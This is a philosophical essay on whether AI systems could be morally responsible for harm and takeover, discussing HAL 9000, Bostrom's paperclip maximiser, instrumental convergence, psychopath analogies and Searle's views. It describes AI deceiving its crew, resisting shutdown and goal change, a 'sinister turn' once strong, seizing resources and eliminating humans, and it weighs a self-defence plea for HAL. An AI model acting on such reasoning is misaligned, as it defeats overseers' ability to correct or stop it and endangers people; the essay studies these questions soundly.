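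If a machine can deserve credit in this way, perhaps it can deserve blame too. But Deep Blue had no opportunity to do wrong. It could not cheat, which is the only way to do wrong within a game of chess. A human grandmaster might deserve blame for not deliberately losing a game to save a life, but Deep Blue had no information about anything beyond the board.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Dennett argues that to act in the wider world, Deep Blue would have to keep track of its own thinking, or it would waste time on dead ends and bad habits. It would need higher-order intentionality, meaning beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires, including its own. Dennett considers this necessary for moral responsibility. Deep Blue avoided searching the same line of play twice, but its designers had fixed that policy and it could not examine or revise it. HAL seems able to do much more. It remarks that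 it has never seen anything quite like the antenna problem, so it recognises that the problem is new to it, and it complains that it cannot put its suspicions about the mission out of its mind.

Dennett argued for this requirement in *Conditions of Personhood* (1976). People are responsible for an act only if they were aware of what they were doing, because only then can they explain their reasons and answer objections to them. Someone who cannot take part in this exchange cannot be argued out of anything, so it makes no sense to hold them responsible. The exchange also depends on beliefs about other minds, because to tell you something, I have to intend that you recognise what I intend.

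Deception is a good test, because a deceiver tries to give someone else a false belief. Dennett describes a dog that wanted its owner's chair. It scratched at the door as if to go out, and when the owner got up, it took the chair. The dog may have meant its owner to believe that it wanted to go out, or it may have learned only that scratching makes the owner stand up. A trick invented for the occasion would be better evidence. In Clarke's novel, HAL invents one when it fakes an antenna failure to cut off a message from Earth ordering the crew to disconnect it. Some real AI models have also deceived people.

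But this test is quite easy to pass. Dennett thinks a bird that fakes a broken wing to lure a fox away from its nest has second-order intentions, because the best explanation of the trick is that it gives the fox a false belief. Nobody would blame the bird for lying, so Dennett adds a requirement from Harry Frankfurt: a person must be able to want different desires from the ones they have, and to want those desires to govern what they do. A smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes meets this requirement, but Frankfurt thinks animals and small children do not.

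It is hard to say whether HAL meets the condition of higher-order intentionality. The conflict between telling the truth and hiding it is destroying HAL, but Clarke writes that HAL would deny making mistakes, like a neurotic who cannot observe his own symptoms. A system that cannot see what is going wrong in its own thinking is poorly placed to want to change it, so HAL's higher-order intentionality may fail where it would have helped.

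Dennett also thinks a moral agent needs some understanding of human life, although not much, since people still blame men who are too obtuse to see women as people. In the 1990s he expected machines to acquire this understanding through years of learning in a body, and he bet on Cog, a humanoid robot that researchers at MIT were building. Programming in the knowledge by hand would have taken hundreds of person-centuries. Language models have since learned a great deal of it from text. This counts against his bet but not against his account of responsibility, because he thought a body was necessary only in practice.

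### What HAL could plead

If HAL can be guilty, it can also have an excuse, and Dennett considers the excuses a person might offer.

HAL might have been insane. As Bowman disconnects it, HAL says it is afraid, and this may be more than a stock phrase. A machine that has to make quick decisions in a complicated world might need something like emotions to shift its attention and set its priorities, and those states could go wrong as human emotions do. A blown fuse might have unbalanced HAL, or the stress of the mission might have done so gradually. If investigators confirmed either, Dennett would accept a plea of diminished responsibility.

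HAL might also have been the victim of something like brainwashing. Clarke writes of HAL's training for the mission, and training can make people either more responsible or less. Dennett, like Fischer and Ravizza, thinks this depends on whether the agent can still respond to reasons afterwards. The only sign that HAL had lost this ability is that it made a mistake, although its makers had described its model as incapable of error. Dennett finds this sign unconvincing, because a program that takes shortcuts to save time must sometimes be wrong.

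Clarke's sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two*, offers some evidence that HAL could respond to reasons. HAL's creator restarts it and explains that the crew of a second ship can escape only if HAL is left behind, and HAL willingly sacrifices itself. But by then HAL no longer had a secret to keep, so this doesn't prove it could have responded the same way during the original mission.

The last plea is self-defence. In the novel, HAL expects disconnection to throw it into an "unimaginable state of unconsciousness". Acting as HAL's lawyer, Dennett argues that Bowman committed assault, not murder, because Bowman removed the memory modules without smashing them. But HAL may not have known that disconnection was reversible, and its trainers might be to blame for not telling it. If HAL reasonably thought it was about to die, it had the same reason to fight back as a person would. It may also have believed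 that the mission would fail without it, and a person who thought the mission mattered more than anything else might have done the same.

The two parts of this defence apply to different victims. Self-defence might excuse the attacks on Poole and Bowman, who had discussed disconnecting HAL, but not the killing of the three sleepers, who knew nothing about the plan and threatened nobody. Only the importance of the mission could excuse that, and no court would accept this excuse from a person who had killed three sleeping colleagues to protect a project. Instead of killing, HAL could have told the astronauts that it knew about their plan and argued against it.

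The pleas don't fit together very well either. A defendant who pleads insanity is usually claiming to have been unable to respond to reasons, while one who pleads self-defence is claiming to have acted for a very good reason. Self-defence also assumes that HAL had something of its own to lose, which would make it a moral patient as well as an agent.

The humans still bear some responsibility. In *2010*, HAL's creator traces the breakdown to the contradictory orders. HAL was built for accuracy and controlled the crew's air, so whoever told it to deceive the crew took a serious risk with their lives.

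### Could HAL have done otherwise?

List has a more systematic way to find out whether HAL was in control. He holds that a system has free will if it meets three conditions, perhaps with some fine-tuning:

1. **Intentional agency.** It can act in the full sense, as a sleepwalker cannot.
2. **Alternative possibilities.** It has different courses of action to choose from.
3. **Causal control.** Its beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of what it does.

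In the third condition, a mental state is the difference-making cause of an act if two counterfactuals are true. Without that state, the agent would not have performed the act. And if the agent had been in that state in other, similar circumstances, it would still have performed the act. When I raise my arm to vote, both are true of my intention to vote "yes".

In HAL's case, the relevant state is its intention to stop the crew from disconnecting it. Early in the film, Bowman leaves the ship to fetch the antenna part, and HAL lets him back in. Later, when HAL knows the crew plans to disconnect it, it keeps the doors shut. This supports the first counterfactual. HAL also uses a pod, the life support and the doors to pursue the same end, so a fault in any one piece of equipment would not explain what happened. This supports the second. Neither counterfactual holds for the robot arm in the Kawasaki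 factory, because it had no intention that could have made a difference.

HAL's intention explains why it kept Bowman out better than the exact state of its circuits does. If a few transistors had been in a different state, HAL would presumably still have kept him out, so their exact state did not make the difference. List makes the same point about people, whose actions vary much more regularly with their intentions than with the state of any particular neuron.

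The two counterfactuals do not show where an intention came from. Both could still be true if HAL had formed its murderous intention because a cosmic ray damaged a chip. HAL could therefore have causal control in List's sense and still plead insanity.

The second condition seems harder for a computer to meet. If HAL runs on deterministic algorithms, the state of its circuits and the input it receives fix what it does next, so it never seems to have an alternative. In a recent survey, almost 60% of philosophers said free will is compatible with determinism. But some of them think so because they don't believe free will requires alternatives, and List can't use that answer.

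List replies that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. Suppose we say only that HAL knows about the plan, wants the mission to succeed and has Bowman waiting outside. Many different arrangements of its circuits would fit this description. With some, HAL might keep the door shut, and with others it might open the door and argue. Each arrangement determines what happens next, but at the level of beliefs and desires both outcomes are open. List thinks this is the level that matters for free will, because it is the level at which we explain choices. When we say that HAL kept the door shut *because* it wanted to save the mission, we already assume that opening it was an option.

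One could object that HAL's circuits were in only one of these states. If that state led HAL to keep Bowman out, then HAL could not have opened the door, and only machines resembling it could have. But if physics is deterministic, the same is true of people and their brains. List's argument puts HAL in the same position as a human defendant, which is all a prosecutor needs. It won't persuade someone who doubts that humans have free will.

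In *What are the moral implications of intelligent AGI?*, Boden considers determinism largely irrelevant to moral responsibility. Chance at the moment of decision would undermine responsibility, because the agent would not control the result. Boden contrasts a female cricket, which finds a mate by a fixed reflex, with a woman looking for a partner, who can plan, compare options and weigh the search against everything else she wants. Philosophers influenced by AI understand freedom as this kind of complexity, which an artificial system with human-level intelligence would also have. But Boden doubts that it makes sense to say a machine's motives matter to it.

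List draws a good deal on Dennett's account, but the two disagree about whether acting freely requires alternatives. Martin Luther, refusing to renounce his criticism of the Church, is supposed to have said "Here I stand; I can do no other". Dennett argued in 1984 that Luther acted freely even if this was literally true, because the act was his own. List thinks Luther could have given in, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. In other work, though, Dennett accepted that agents in a deterministic world can have alternatives.

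HAL's refusal to open the door resembles Luther's refusal to recant. HAL puts the mission first, but that would not make its refusal unfree on either List's account of free will or the one Dennett gave in 1984. The difference between the accounts would matter more for a machine whose designers had left it no alternative even at the level of its beliefs and desires. That machine would lack free will on List's account but might still count as free on Dennett's.

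### Are HAL's beliefs a useful fiction?

Both accounts depend on HAL having beliefs and intentions. A critic may say that these are only a convenient way of talking about a machine that follows instructions, as when people say that a thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer. In 1971 Dennett thought such doubts were misplaced, because we make the same predictions whether we call the machine's states beliefs or something else. That is a good answer for someone playing chess against the machine, but it is less satisfying in a murder trial, where a conviction depends on what the defendant really intended.

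List gives a more realist answer. He treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence that a system is an agent, whereas Dennett sometimes treats it as the definition of one. A driving licence, for example, is evidence that I can drive, but it isn't what makes me able to. Similarly, physicists believe gravity is real because it explains so well how things move. HAL could still be an agent even if someone could describe it purely in terms of its algorithms. A neuroscientist could describe a voter purely in terms of neurons, and it would still be true that she voted for the party she preferred.

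Thermostats don't have free will on List's account, because he ascribes it only where treating a system as an agent that makes choices explains its behavior clearly better than the alternatives do. He excludes chess computers for the same reason, since a rule that assigns a move to every position would explain their play equally well. Their case is less clear, because the rule may just be the computer's goal in another form, as List acknowledges in a footnote, and Dennett argued that no opponent could use such a rule in practice. But these doubts don't extend to HAL, which is clearly an agent by List's test because it lies, plans and changes its methods.

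Whether today's language models have beliefs is more disputed. They may give different users inconsistent answers, and some critics think they only reproduce statistical patterns in text. List replies that an accurate internal picture of the world would help a system predict text, so training could produce beliefs as a by-product. He cites research that found stable representations of places and dates inside such models. Some philosophers think belief requires consciousness, but he does not assume this.

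Even if HAL has free will, it may not be morally responsible. List thinks great apes probably meet his three conditions, but we don't put them on trial, because they largely lack the capacity to think in moral terms. To convict HAL, a jury would have to believe that HAL could understand the deaths of four people as a reason not to carry out its plan.

The film offers little evidence that HAL understood why killing was wrong, and much stronger evidence that it meant to kill. When Bowman begins to disconnect HAL, it admits to some poor decisions and declares its enthusiasm for the mission. Dennett places this declaration somewhere between sincerity and a desperate ploy.

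### Switching HAL off

If HAL was a murderer, few people would object to Bowman disconnecting it. But HAL may have been insane, or may never have been a moral agent. Philosophers who write about self-defence have asked whether you may kill a person who threatens your life through no fault of their own.

In *Self-Defense*, Thomson (1991) considers three men, each of whom will kill you unless you kill him. The first is trying to run you over with a truck because he hates you. The second is doing the same, but he is blameless, because a villain has injected him with a drug that made him temporarily insane. The third is a fat man whom a villain has pushed off a cliff, and he will crush you unless you deflect him to his death. Thomson thinks you may kill any of them to save yourself. Each is about to violate your right not to be killed, so he has no right that you not kill him. She argues that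 violating a right requires neither fault nor even agency. On this view, Bowman may disconnect HAL whether or not HAL is guilty. But Thomson also holds that you may not kill a bystander to save your own life, so HAL had no right to kill the sleepers even if being disconnected would have killed it.

In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, McMahan (2005) disagrees about the man who falls from the cliff. A falling boulder cannot violate anyone's rights, and the man has no more control over where he lands than a boulder has. McMahan thinks people lose their protection against being killed only if they are morally responsible for an unjust threat, even if they are not at fault. A careful driver whose car goes out of control is responsible because he chose to drive, knowing that it carried a small risk to others. But a man about to press a button on his phone is not responsible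 if a villain has secretly connected the button to a bomb.

If HAL was not responsible for what it did, McMahan's view implies that it was not liable to be killed, so killing it would wrong it, assuming it can be wronged. If it cannot, turning it off needs no more justification than stopping a boulder. Even if killing HAL would wrong it, Bowman might be justified, because McMahan accepts that averting a disaster can sometimes justify killing someone who is not liable. Bowman also did less than kill HAL, because he removed memory modules that someone could put back, and in the sequel HAL's creator gets it working again.

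The astronauts made their plan before HAL had hurt anybody, when they knew only that the computer controlling their air had apparently made a mistake. Thomson's argument is about threats that will certainly kill you, and she leaves open what you may do when the harm is only probable. People trying to prevent a takeover would usually have to decide while the harm was only probable, because a takeover is by definition irreversible. As long as they could turn the system back on if they were wrong, they would need much less evidence to justify shutting it down than to justify killing a person.

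## The paperclip maximiser: can an agent be blamed for goals others gave it?

HAL had conflicting orders and seems to have been afraid. A machine might also kill everybody without any fear, conflict or malfunction, by pursuing the goal its makers gave it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described such a machine in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). In his example, well-meaning programmers mistakenly give a superintelligence the top goal of making paperclips. It starts turning the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

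The paperclip maximiser is an intentional agent that causes the disaster without hating anyone, and it can predict exactly what will happen to people. But it may not be able to respond to moral reasons, and it did not choose its goal.

### How a harmless goal leads to a takeover

Bostrom set out the two ideas behind the case in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, which can serve any end. An evolved alien would probably care about food, injury and its young, but a designed mind need not care about any of these. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build a machine whose only goal is to count grains of sand than one with human values.

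The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the move from this claim to a much stronger one about how likely hostile AI is. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic, because what an evolved creature learns depends on what it needs, so its intelligence and values develop together. That may be true of animals but not of every machine people could design. Even if nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximiser, we can still ask whether it would be guilty.

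The second idea, instrumental convergence, extends the point that resources help with almost any goal. Bostrom thinks the same is true of several other intermediate goals, such as survival, so he expects many intelligent agents to pursue them. For the paperclip maximiser, the reasoning goes like this:

1. It will make more paperclips if it is still running next year, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off.
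2. It will make more if it still wants paperclips next year, so it has a reason to stop people from changing its goal.
3. Better reasoning and better technology would let it make paperclips more efficiently, so it has a reason to improve both.
4. Paperclips require matter and energy, so it has a reason to acquire as much of them as it can.
5. People might interfere with it, and their bodies contain useful matter. Once it is strong enough to defeat them, it can make more paperclips by getting rid of them than by cooperating.

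The machine might behave very well while people were still powerful, because helping them could be the best way to get paperclips. Once it no longer was, Bostrom writes, the machine's behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn", though its goal would be the same.

A modest goal may not prevent this. A machine that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use extra resources to check that it had counted correctly. Each check would make it slightly more certain, so it would keep acquiring resources if doing so had no downside and it had nothing better to do.

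Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking relies on the same reasoning, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that it conflates two claims. Even if power would help agents achieve many goals, it doesn't follow that they will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Predicting a takeover requires the still stronger claim that agents will pursue power even if doing so permanently disempowers humanity. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar point about survival, which may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole, just as a bodyguard who wants to live might still step in front of a bullet.

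These objections don't apply to the paperclip maximiser, because it has only one final goal and so nothing to weigh against power. But they do give us reason to doubt that real systems will resemble it. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. A model's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what it would do in a real one, but it does show that a system can take into account more than the short statement of its goal.

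In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. He asks what we can predict about an agent if we know nothing about its goals and treat them as random. Suppose that being switched off leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose among three others. Its favourite is equally likely to be any of the four, so there is a three in four chance that it would rather stay on. But many choices are between opportunities that differ in kind rather than number. Tarsney proves that no measure of power that works for most goals can rank every pair of options, so in many situations instrumental convergence predicts nothing. It predicts more when an agent could gain near-absolute power, because an agent that can bring about any outcome can bring about its favourite, whatever that is.

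### Could it understand that killing is wrong?

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the usual case for takeover uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Here "intelligence" means general intelligence like that of humans, but greater, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is to have fun, and so let the child win. The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, where "intelligence" means only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal.

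Müller and Cannon think both premises are true if "intelligence" means general intelligence in the first and instrumental intelligence in the second, but they think the conclusion then doesn't follow. If it means general intelligence in both, the second premise looks false, because a machine that could reflect on its goals might give up paperclips, as a human brought up to want nothing else could. If it means instrumental intelligence in both, it is hard to see how the machine would escape human control. Go programs already play far better than people, but like Deep Blue they have no information about anything beyond the board.

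Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. In the takeover story, it can work out that it will lose if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. But it never works out that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon consider this limit on its reasoning arbitrary.

Häggström's reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), accepts that a superintelligence could think about its final goal. But its only standard for judging whether another goal would be better is its present goal. A paperclip maximiser that wonders whether to protect ecosystems instead will ask which choice leads to more paperclips. It would switch only in unusual cases where switching serves that goal. For example, a stronger machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless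 the maximiser adopts the new goal, and promise to preserve a mountain of them if it does.

Häggström argues that the machine could know that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments or reduce the world's happiness, and not care. He thinks ethics would reliably stop it only if three disputed claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels it to act on them. He is sceptical but doesn't rule out that all three are true. He also concedes that his argument is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal like making paperclips. The argument makes the takeover story consistent, which is all the thought experiment needs, but it doesn't show that real machines would be so single-minded.

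Müller and Cannon connect the ability to reflect on goals with moral responsibility, citing Fischer and Ravizza. If they are right, a machine clever enough to take over the world could respond to moral reasons, so people could fairly blame it for a takeover, but it would also be less likely to attempt one. Bostrom allows for a machine that plans superbly but lacks some faculty needed to grasp moral facts fully. Such a machine seems exempt from blame, as a small child is. Häggström's paperclip maximiser is harder to judge because it understands what people mean by "wrong" but is not moved by it.

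### The comparison with psychopaths

Some people seem a little like this. Philosophers debating whether psychopaths deserve blame mostly discuss an idealised psychopath, a generally rational person who cannot see anyone else's pain as a reason not to hurt them.

Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, thinks we should largely excuse psychopaths, and reviews evidence about their moral understanding. Children as young as three say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting someone would still be wrong. In a small study of prisoners, James Blair found that psychopaths did not reliably draw this distinction. They tended to say that every rule held whatever the authorities said, and Blair suspected they were trying to look reformed. When Eyal Aharoni and colleagues removed that incentive by telling participants that exactly half of the acts on a list were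 wrong regardless of the rules, psychopaths sorted the acts as well as the other participants did.

Levy objects that the second study tested only whether participants could tell how normal people would classify the acts. An anthropologist can learn what a society calls wrong without agreeing. He concludes that psychopaths may know the rules but don't believe, in the way other people do, that causing distress is wrong. He also argues that they cannot fully intend to harm someone as a person, because they have trouble imagining themselves in the past and future and so don't grasp what makes being a person valuable. He thinks their acts express at most what other people's acts express when they harm an animal.

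A language model could probably pass a test like Aharoni's, because its training data contains so many people's moral judgments. If Levy is right, passing would show only that it could use moral words as people do. We would need other evidence that it treated suffering as a reason.

Shoemaker (2011), in *Psychopathy, Responsibility, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, doubts that the moral/conventional distinction can settle whether psychopaths are responsible. He denies that they are on other grounds, which Baxter's *Moral Responsibility and the Psychopath* places among accounts based on responsiveness to reasons. Roughly, Shoemaker thinks psychopaths cannot be moved by other people's feelings in the way needed to be accountable to them. One worry is that this excuses too many people, since many ordinary wrongdoers are also unmoved by their victims' distress, so Shoemaker needs a clear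 way to distinguish people who cannot care from those who merely don't.

Talbert (2021), in *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, argues that we may blame psychopaths. Suppose two people injure you to get what they want, and neither stops to ask whether it is justified. The first could have understood why it was wrong, and the second, a psychopath, could not. Both foresaw your injury and acted for the same reason, so Talbert doubts that only the first is open to resentment just because he had an ability he never used. The psychopath treats your pain as no reason to stop, and you can reasonably resent that even if he has no moral concepts.

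Dana Nelkin replies that failing to respect someone is different from disrespecting them. She draws on Gary Watson's example of Psychlops, a creature that can judge only that food is tasty and that whatever gets it tasty food is worth doing. If Psychlops eats you, it has treated your death as unimportant, but it is too simple to be malicious. Talbert answers that human psychopaths are much more sophisticated. They live among other people as colleagues and relatives, weigh many kinds of reasons, and can oppose someone's interests just because they are that person's.

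Like Psychlops, the paperclip maximiser cares about only one thing, but it reasons better than any psychopath. If psychopaths are blameworthy because of their sophisticated reasoning, the machine is blameworthy too. If they are blameworthy because they can turn against people as such, the case for blaming the machine is weaker, since it harms people only to make paperclips.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised a related problem in a 2015 article about autonomous weapons. They describe a soldier who kills only people the laws of war permit him to kill, but who is unmoved by the harm he does. Many people would be uneasy about sending him to war, and Purves and his co-authors think this is because he doesn't act for the right reasons. They doubt that machines can act for reasons at all. That doubt doesn't apply to Bostrom's machine, which acts for reasons by definition, but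 its reasons are always about paperclips, so it would deserve no moral credit for sparing a village because the villagers were useful.

Nelkin uses a similar thought to argue against blame. She imagines a psychopath who enjoys seeing other people have a good time. He does them a lot of good but isn't kind, because he doesn't act for their sake. She infers that the ordinary psychopath isn't cruel either. Talbert thinks something like gratitude towards the pleasant psychopath would still be appropriate. If someone would feel no gratitude towards the paperclip maximiser while it was helpful, they have some reason to doubt that resentment would make sense later.

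### Whose goal is it?

Even if the machine could respond to moral reasons, it might plead that its programmers gave it its goal. Whatever blame they deserve, this would be an odd excuse if it meant only that the goal had a cause, because every human motive presumably has causes too. Derk Pereboom has argued since the 1990s that the excuse is nevertheless good, and that it applies to everyone. He describes four versions of a murder in which Professor Plum kills a woman for selfish reasons, acts on desires he accepts as his own, and can respond to moral reasons.

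1. Neuroscientists control Plum's brain from moment to moment, causing him to reason selfishly.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life so that he would reason in the same way.
3. His family and community trained him to be like this when he was too young to resist.
4. He had an ordinary upbringing, in a world where earlier causes determine everything that happens.

Plum doesn't seem responsible in the first case. Pereboom finds no difference between any case and the next that could make Plum responsible, so he concludes that Plum doesn't deserve blame in the fourth case either. Some opponents say that Plum is hardly an agent while scientists are steering him. Others, such as Michael McKenna, start from the fourth case. They say that Plum may well be responsible there, and that if no difference between the cases matters, he may be responsible even when scientists have programmed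 him.

Alfred Mele's zygote argument, from 2006, involves no interference during the agent's life. A goddess called Diana wants an event to happen in thirty years. The world is deterministic and she knows its laws, so she creates a zygote that will grow into a man named Ernie, who will reason carefully and then bring the event about. If Ernie isn't responsible, it is hard to see why an ordinary person in a deterministic world would be, when the only difference is that nobody planned their actions. Mele doesn't commit himself to this conclusion.

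The paperclip maximiser has a weaker excuse than Ernie in one way, because Diana intended what Ernie did, whereas the programmers never intended the takeover. If Ernie is excused because he was part of someone else's plan, that excuse does not apply to the maximiser.

Susan Wolf's 1987 example of JoJo suggests a different explanation. JoJo is the beloved son of a sadistic dictator. He grows up admiring his father, and as an adult he imprisons and tortures people on a whim, with no regrets about being that kind of person. Wolf doubts that he is responsible, because she thinks his upbringing left him unable to see that his values are wrong. The fact that his upbringing gave him those values would not be enough to excuse him, since other people also get their values from their upbringing. If Wolf is right, the origin of a machine's goal matters only if it also prevents the machine from understanding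 what is wrong with that goal.

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argued in 2019 that a robot could have every ability a moral agent needs and still not be responsible, because engineers had given it its values. They rely on Mele's account of autonomy. In his example, brainwashers turn an easygoing philosopher into a workaholic overnight, giving her the same values as a colleague who developed them through years of her own choices. Only the colleague is autonomous, because the brainwashers bypassed the other philosopher's control over her own mind and gave her values she cannot shed.

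The paperclip maximiser cannot easily shed its goal either. But the brainwashed philosopher had earlier values and a capacity to assess new ones, and her captors bypassed both. The machine had neither for its programmers to bypass. In that respect it is more like a newborn, who has desires before it can judge them. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore need to explain why getting one's first values from an engineer is worse than getting them from genes and parents.

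People can criticise the values they grew up with and sometimes abandon them. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't care much for children now but decides to have a child, expecting to come to love it for its own sake. The paperclip maximiser would make a change like that only if it expected more paperclips as a result. This is a better answer than saying that engineers choose a machine's values on purpose, because parents also try to shape their children's values, and a machine with the same goal and abilities would be no more dangerous or callous if its goal had arisen by accident.

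On this view, whether a machine can be excused because others gave it its goals depends largely on its ability to assess them. Pereboom would disagree, because he thinks that even people don't deserve blame for how they use that ability. But anyone who blames ordinary people, even though they didn't choose their upbringing, needs a further reason to excuse a machine that didn't choose its goal.

### Is training more like upbringing or manipulation?

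Programmers train modern AI models with rewards, which looks more like raising a child than writing a final goal as a line of code. In *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, Arvan (2022) discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's proposal to model machines' moral learning on that of children, who start by trusting and imitating the people around them and learn from their reactions. Arvan also notes that a system that behaves well in tests may not do so in the outside world, just as a child who behaves well at home may behave very differently at university.

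Training can also produce goals that nobody chose. Thorstad describes an agent whose task was to open chests with keys. It learned to value the keys too, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. If a powerful system acquired a destructive goal this way, its claim that its makers had given it that goal would be misleading. They would have caused the goal without intending it, much as parents can cause a bad habit they were trying to prevent.

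In other respects, manipulation is a closer comparison than upbringing. Developers can copy a model, try different training on each copy and discard the ones they don't like. A child can object to what its parents tell it, and good parents want it to make up its own mind eventually. At the start of training, the model has no values for developers to override. But if later training changed the values of a model that could already reason about them, and did so without engaging that reasoning, the model would be more like the brainwashed philosopher.

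### Making machines more like us

If the paperclip maximiser escapes blame because it lacks human moral understanding, developers might try to give machines that understanding. Arvan thinks this would create a new problem. He compares three kinds of artificial moral agent, using "moral agent" loosely for any machine that people design to behave morally:

- **Inhuman agents** follow moral principles without understanding them as people do. In the film *I, Robot*, a computer programmed to protect humans decides to enslave them for their own good.
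- **Better-human agents** think somewhat as people do but without failings such as selfishness. The risk is that they become zealots, like the villain Thanos in *Avengers: Infinity War*, who kills half of all living things so that the rest can live sustainably.
- **Human-like agents** understand morality in much the way people do, and would probably share human weaknesses.

Human-like agents would be the easiest to blame. But people often act selfishly even when they know better, which is one reason they need laws. A machine with the same temptations and far greater abilities might try to dominate humans. Arvan thinks such machines would plausibly also be conscious and have rights. People might protect themselves by installing kill switches or making the machines unable to object to their treatment, but if the machines were persons, this could amount to slavery.

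Arvan's New Control Problem is how to stop humans and AI from controlling each other unjustly, whereas the usual control problem is how humans can keep control of AI. He draws on David Hume and John Rawls, who thought that justice is realistic only between parties with roughly similar powers, so that none can dominate the others. Humans and advanced machines would probably not meet that condition, and Arvan doubts there is a good way to change that. His argument assumes that machines with human-like understanding would also be selfish like humans, but machines that never had to compete for food or status may not be.

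He also cites Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who argue that human-like AI would be entitled to time to explore its values and perhaps change them. A machine that had done so couldn't excuse its actions by saying that its makers had fixed its goals. But its makers could no longer be sure that it would keep the goals they had given it, including any goal of leaving humans in charge.

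## A takeover by a machine that feels nothing: is consciousness required?

The human-like machines that worry Arvan would probably have experiences. Suppose instead that a system with no phenomenal consciousness takes over the world. There is nothing it is like to be this system, just as there is presumably nothing it is like to be a pocket calculator. Yet it breaks into the computers that control the power grid, talks engineers into helping it, and prepares for every attempt to stop it. When people ask why it is taking over, it answers fluently, and it can explain in detail why they think the takeover is wrong.

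The philosopher John Searle gave one argument that suggests both that no one should fear a machine that feels nothing and that such a machine could not be guilty of anything.

### Searle's reassurance

Searle made the argument in *What Your Computer Can't Know* (2014), a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a book by Floridi. He starts by distinguishing what he calls observer-independent features of the world, which exist whatever anyone thinks, from observer-relative ones, which exist only because of people's attitudes. In an essay on the review for The Hedgehog Review (2014), Ned O'Gorman gives mountains and molecules as examples of the first kind and money and marriage as examples of the second. A banknote, for instance, is money only because people treat it as money.

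Searle thinks computation in a machine is like money. When a person adds two and two, the adding is a real psychological event. When a calculator does it, the only observer-independent events are electrical changes, and they count as addition because people interpret them that way. From here he reasons roughly as follows:

1. Apart from anyone's interpretation, a computer only passes through a series of electrical states.
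2. Those states amount to computing, playing chess or wanting something only relative to a conscious being who could interpret them.
3. So a computer has no beliefs, desires or motives of its own.
4. A superintelligence that maliciously set out to destroy us would need real motives.
5. So there is no real danger of superintelligent computers rising up and killing us all by themselves.

Dennett gave Deep Blue credit for beating Kasparov, but Searle denies that it literally played chess, because he thinks a player has to be conscious of playing. This fits his 1980 Chinese room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for answering Chinese messages. The man's answers look fluent, but he doesn't understand them, and Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. Many critics reply that the man is only part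 of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese.

Searle thought an artificial brain might be conscious, even without a living body, if it duplicated the causal powers of a real brain, perhaps in quite different materials. In the same way, an artificial heart pumps blood, whereas a computer model of a heart does not. He also found it easy to imagine people programming robots to kill every human in sight, so his reassurance covers only machines that set out to kill people on their own.

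The second step is controversial. In Preston's reconstruction, Searle's reason for it is that computation is defined by syntax, the rules for handling symbols, and that physics alone doesn't make anything a symbol, so somebody has to assign that role. White objects that Searle draws too much from the fact that whether an explanation works can depend on how we describe things. Suppose a bridge fell because a bolt sheared. Saying that it fell because the thing Smith sold on Tuesday sheared explains much less, even if that thing was the bolt. But whether the bolt sheared does not depend on any observer.

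Floridi complained in a letter to The New York Review of Books that Searle had misread his book. He agreed that digital systems cannot think or know anything, but he thought Searle was wrong to treat every phenomenon as either relative or absolute. For example, whether something is food depends on both the substance and the animal that eats it, yet sand is never food, whatever anyone thinks. Searle replied that information always depends on conscious minds. Their exchange wasn't about takeover, but Floridi's example suggests a similar account of machines' goals. Whether a system is trying to control a power grid may depend on how it is connected to the grid and what it does when engineers obstruct it, and those relations would hold even if nobody interpreted them.

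### Danger without malice

Even if Searle is right about motives, his conclusion about danger doesn't follow. In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, Hibbard (2014) replies that the danger lies in what a machine does, whether or not it is conscious. Self-driving cars can already hurt people, which is why Google worked so hard on the safety of its own, and computers that ran the whole world economy could do far more harm. One danger Hibbard describes is that a machine built to win people's approval might alter them so that they approve of whatever it does, which would require no malice.

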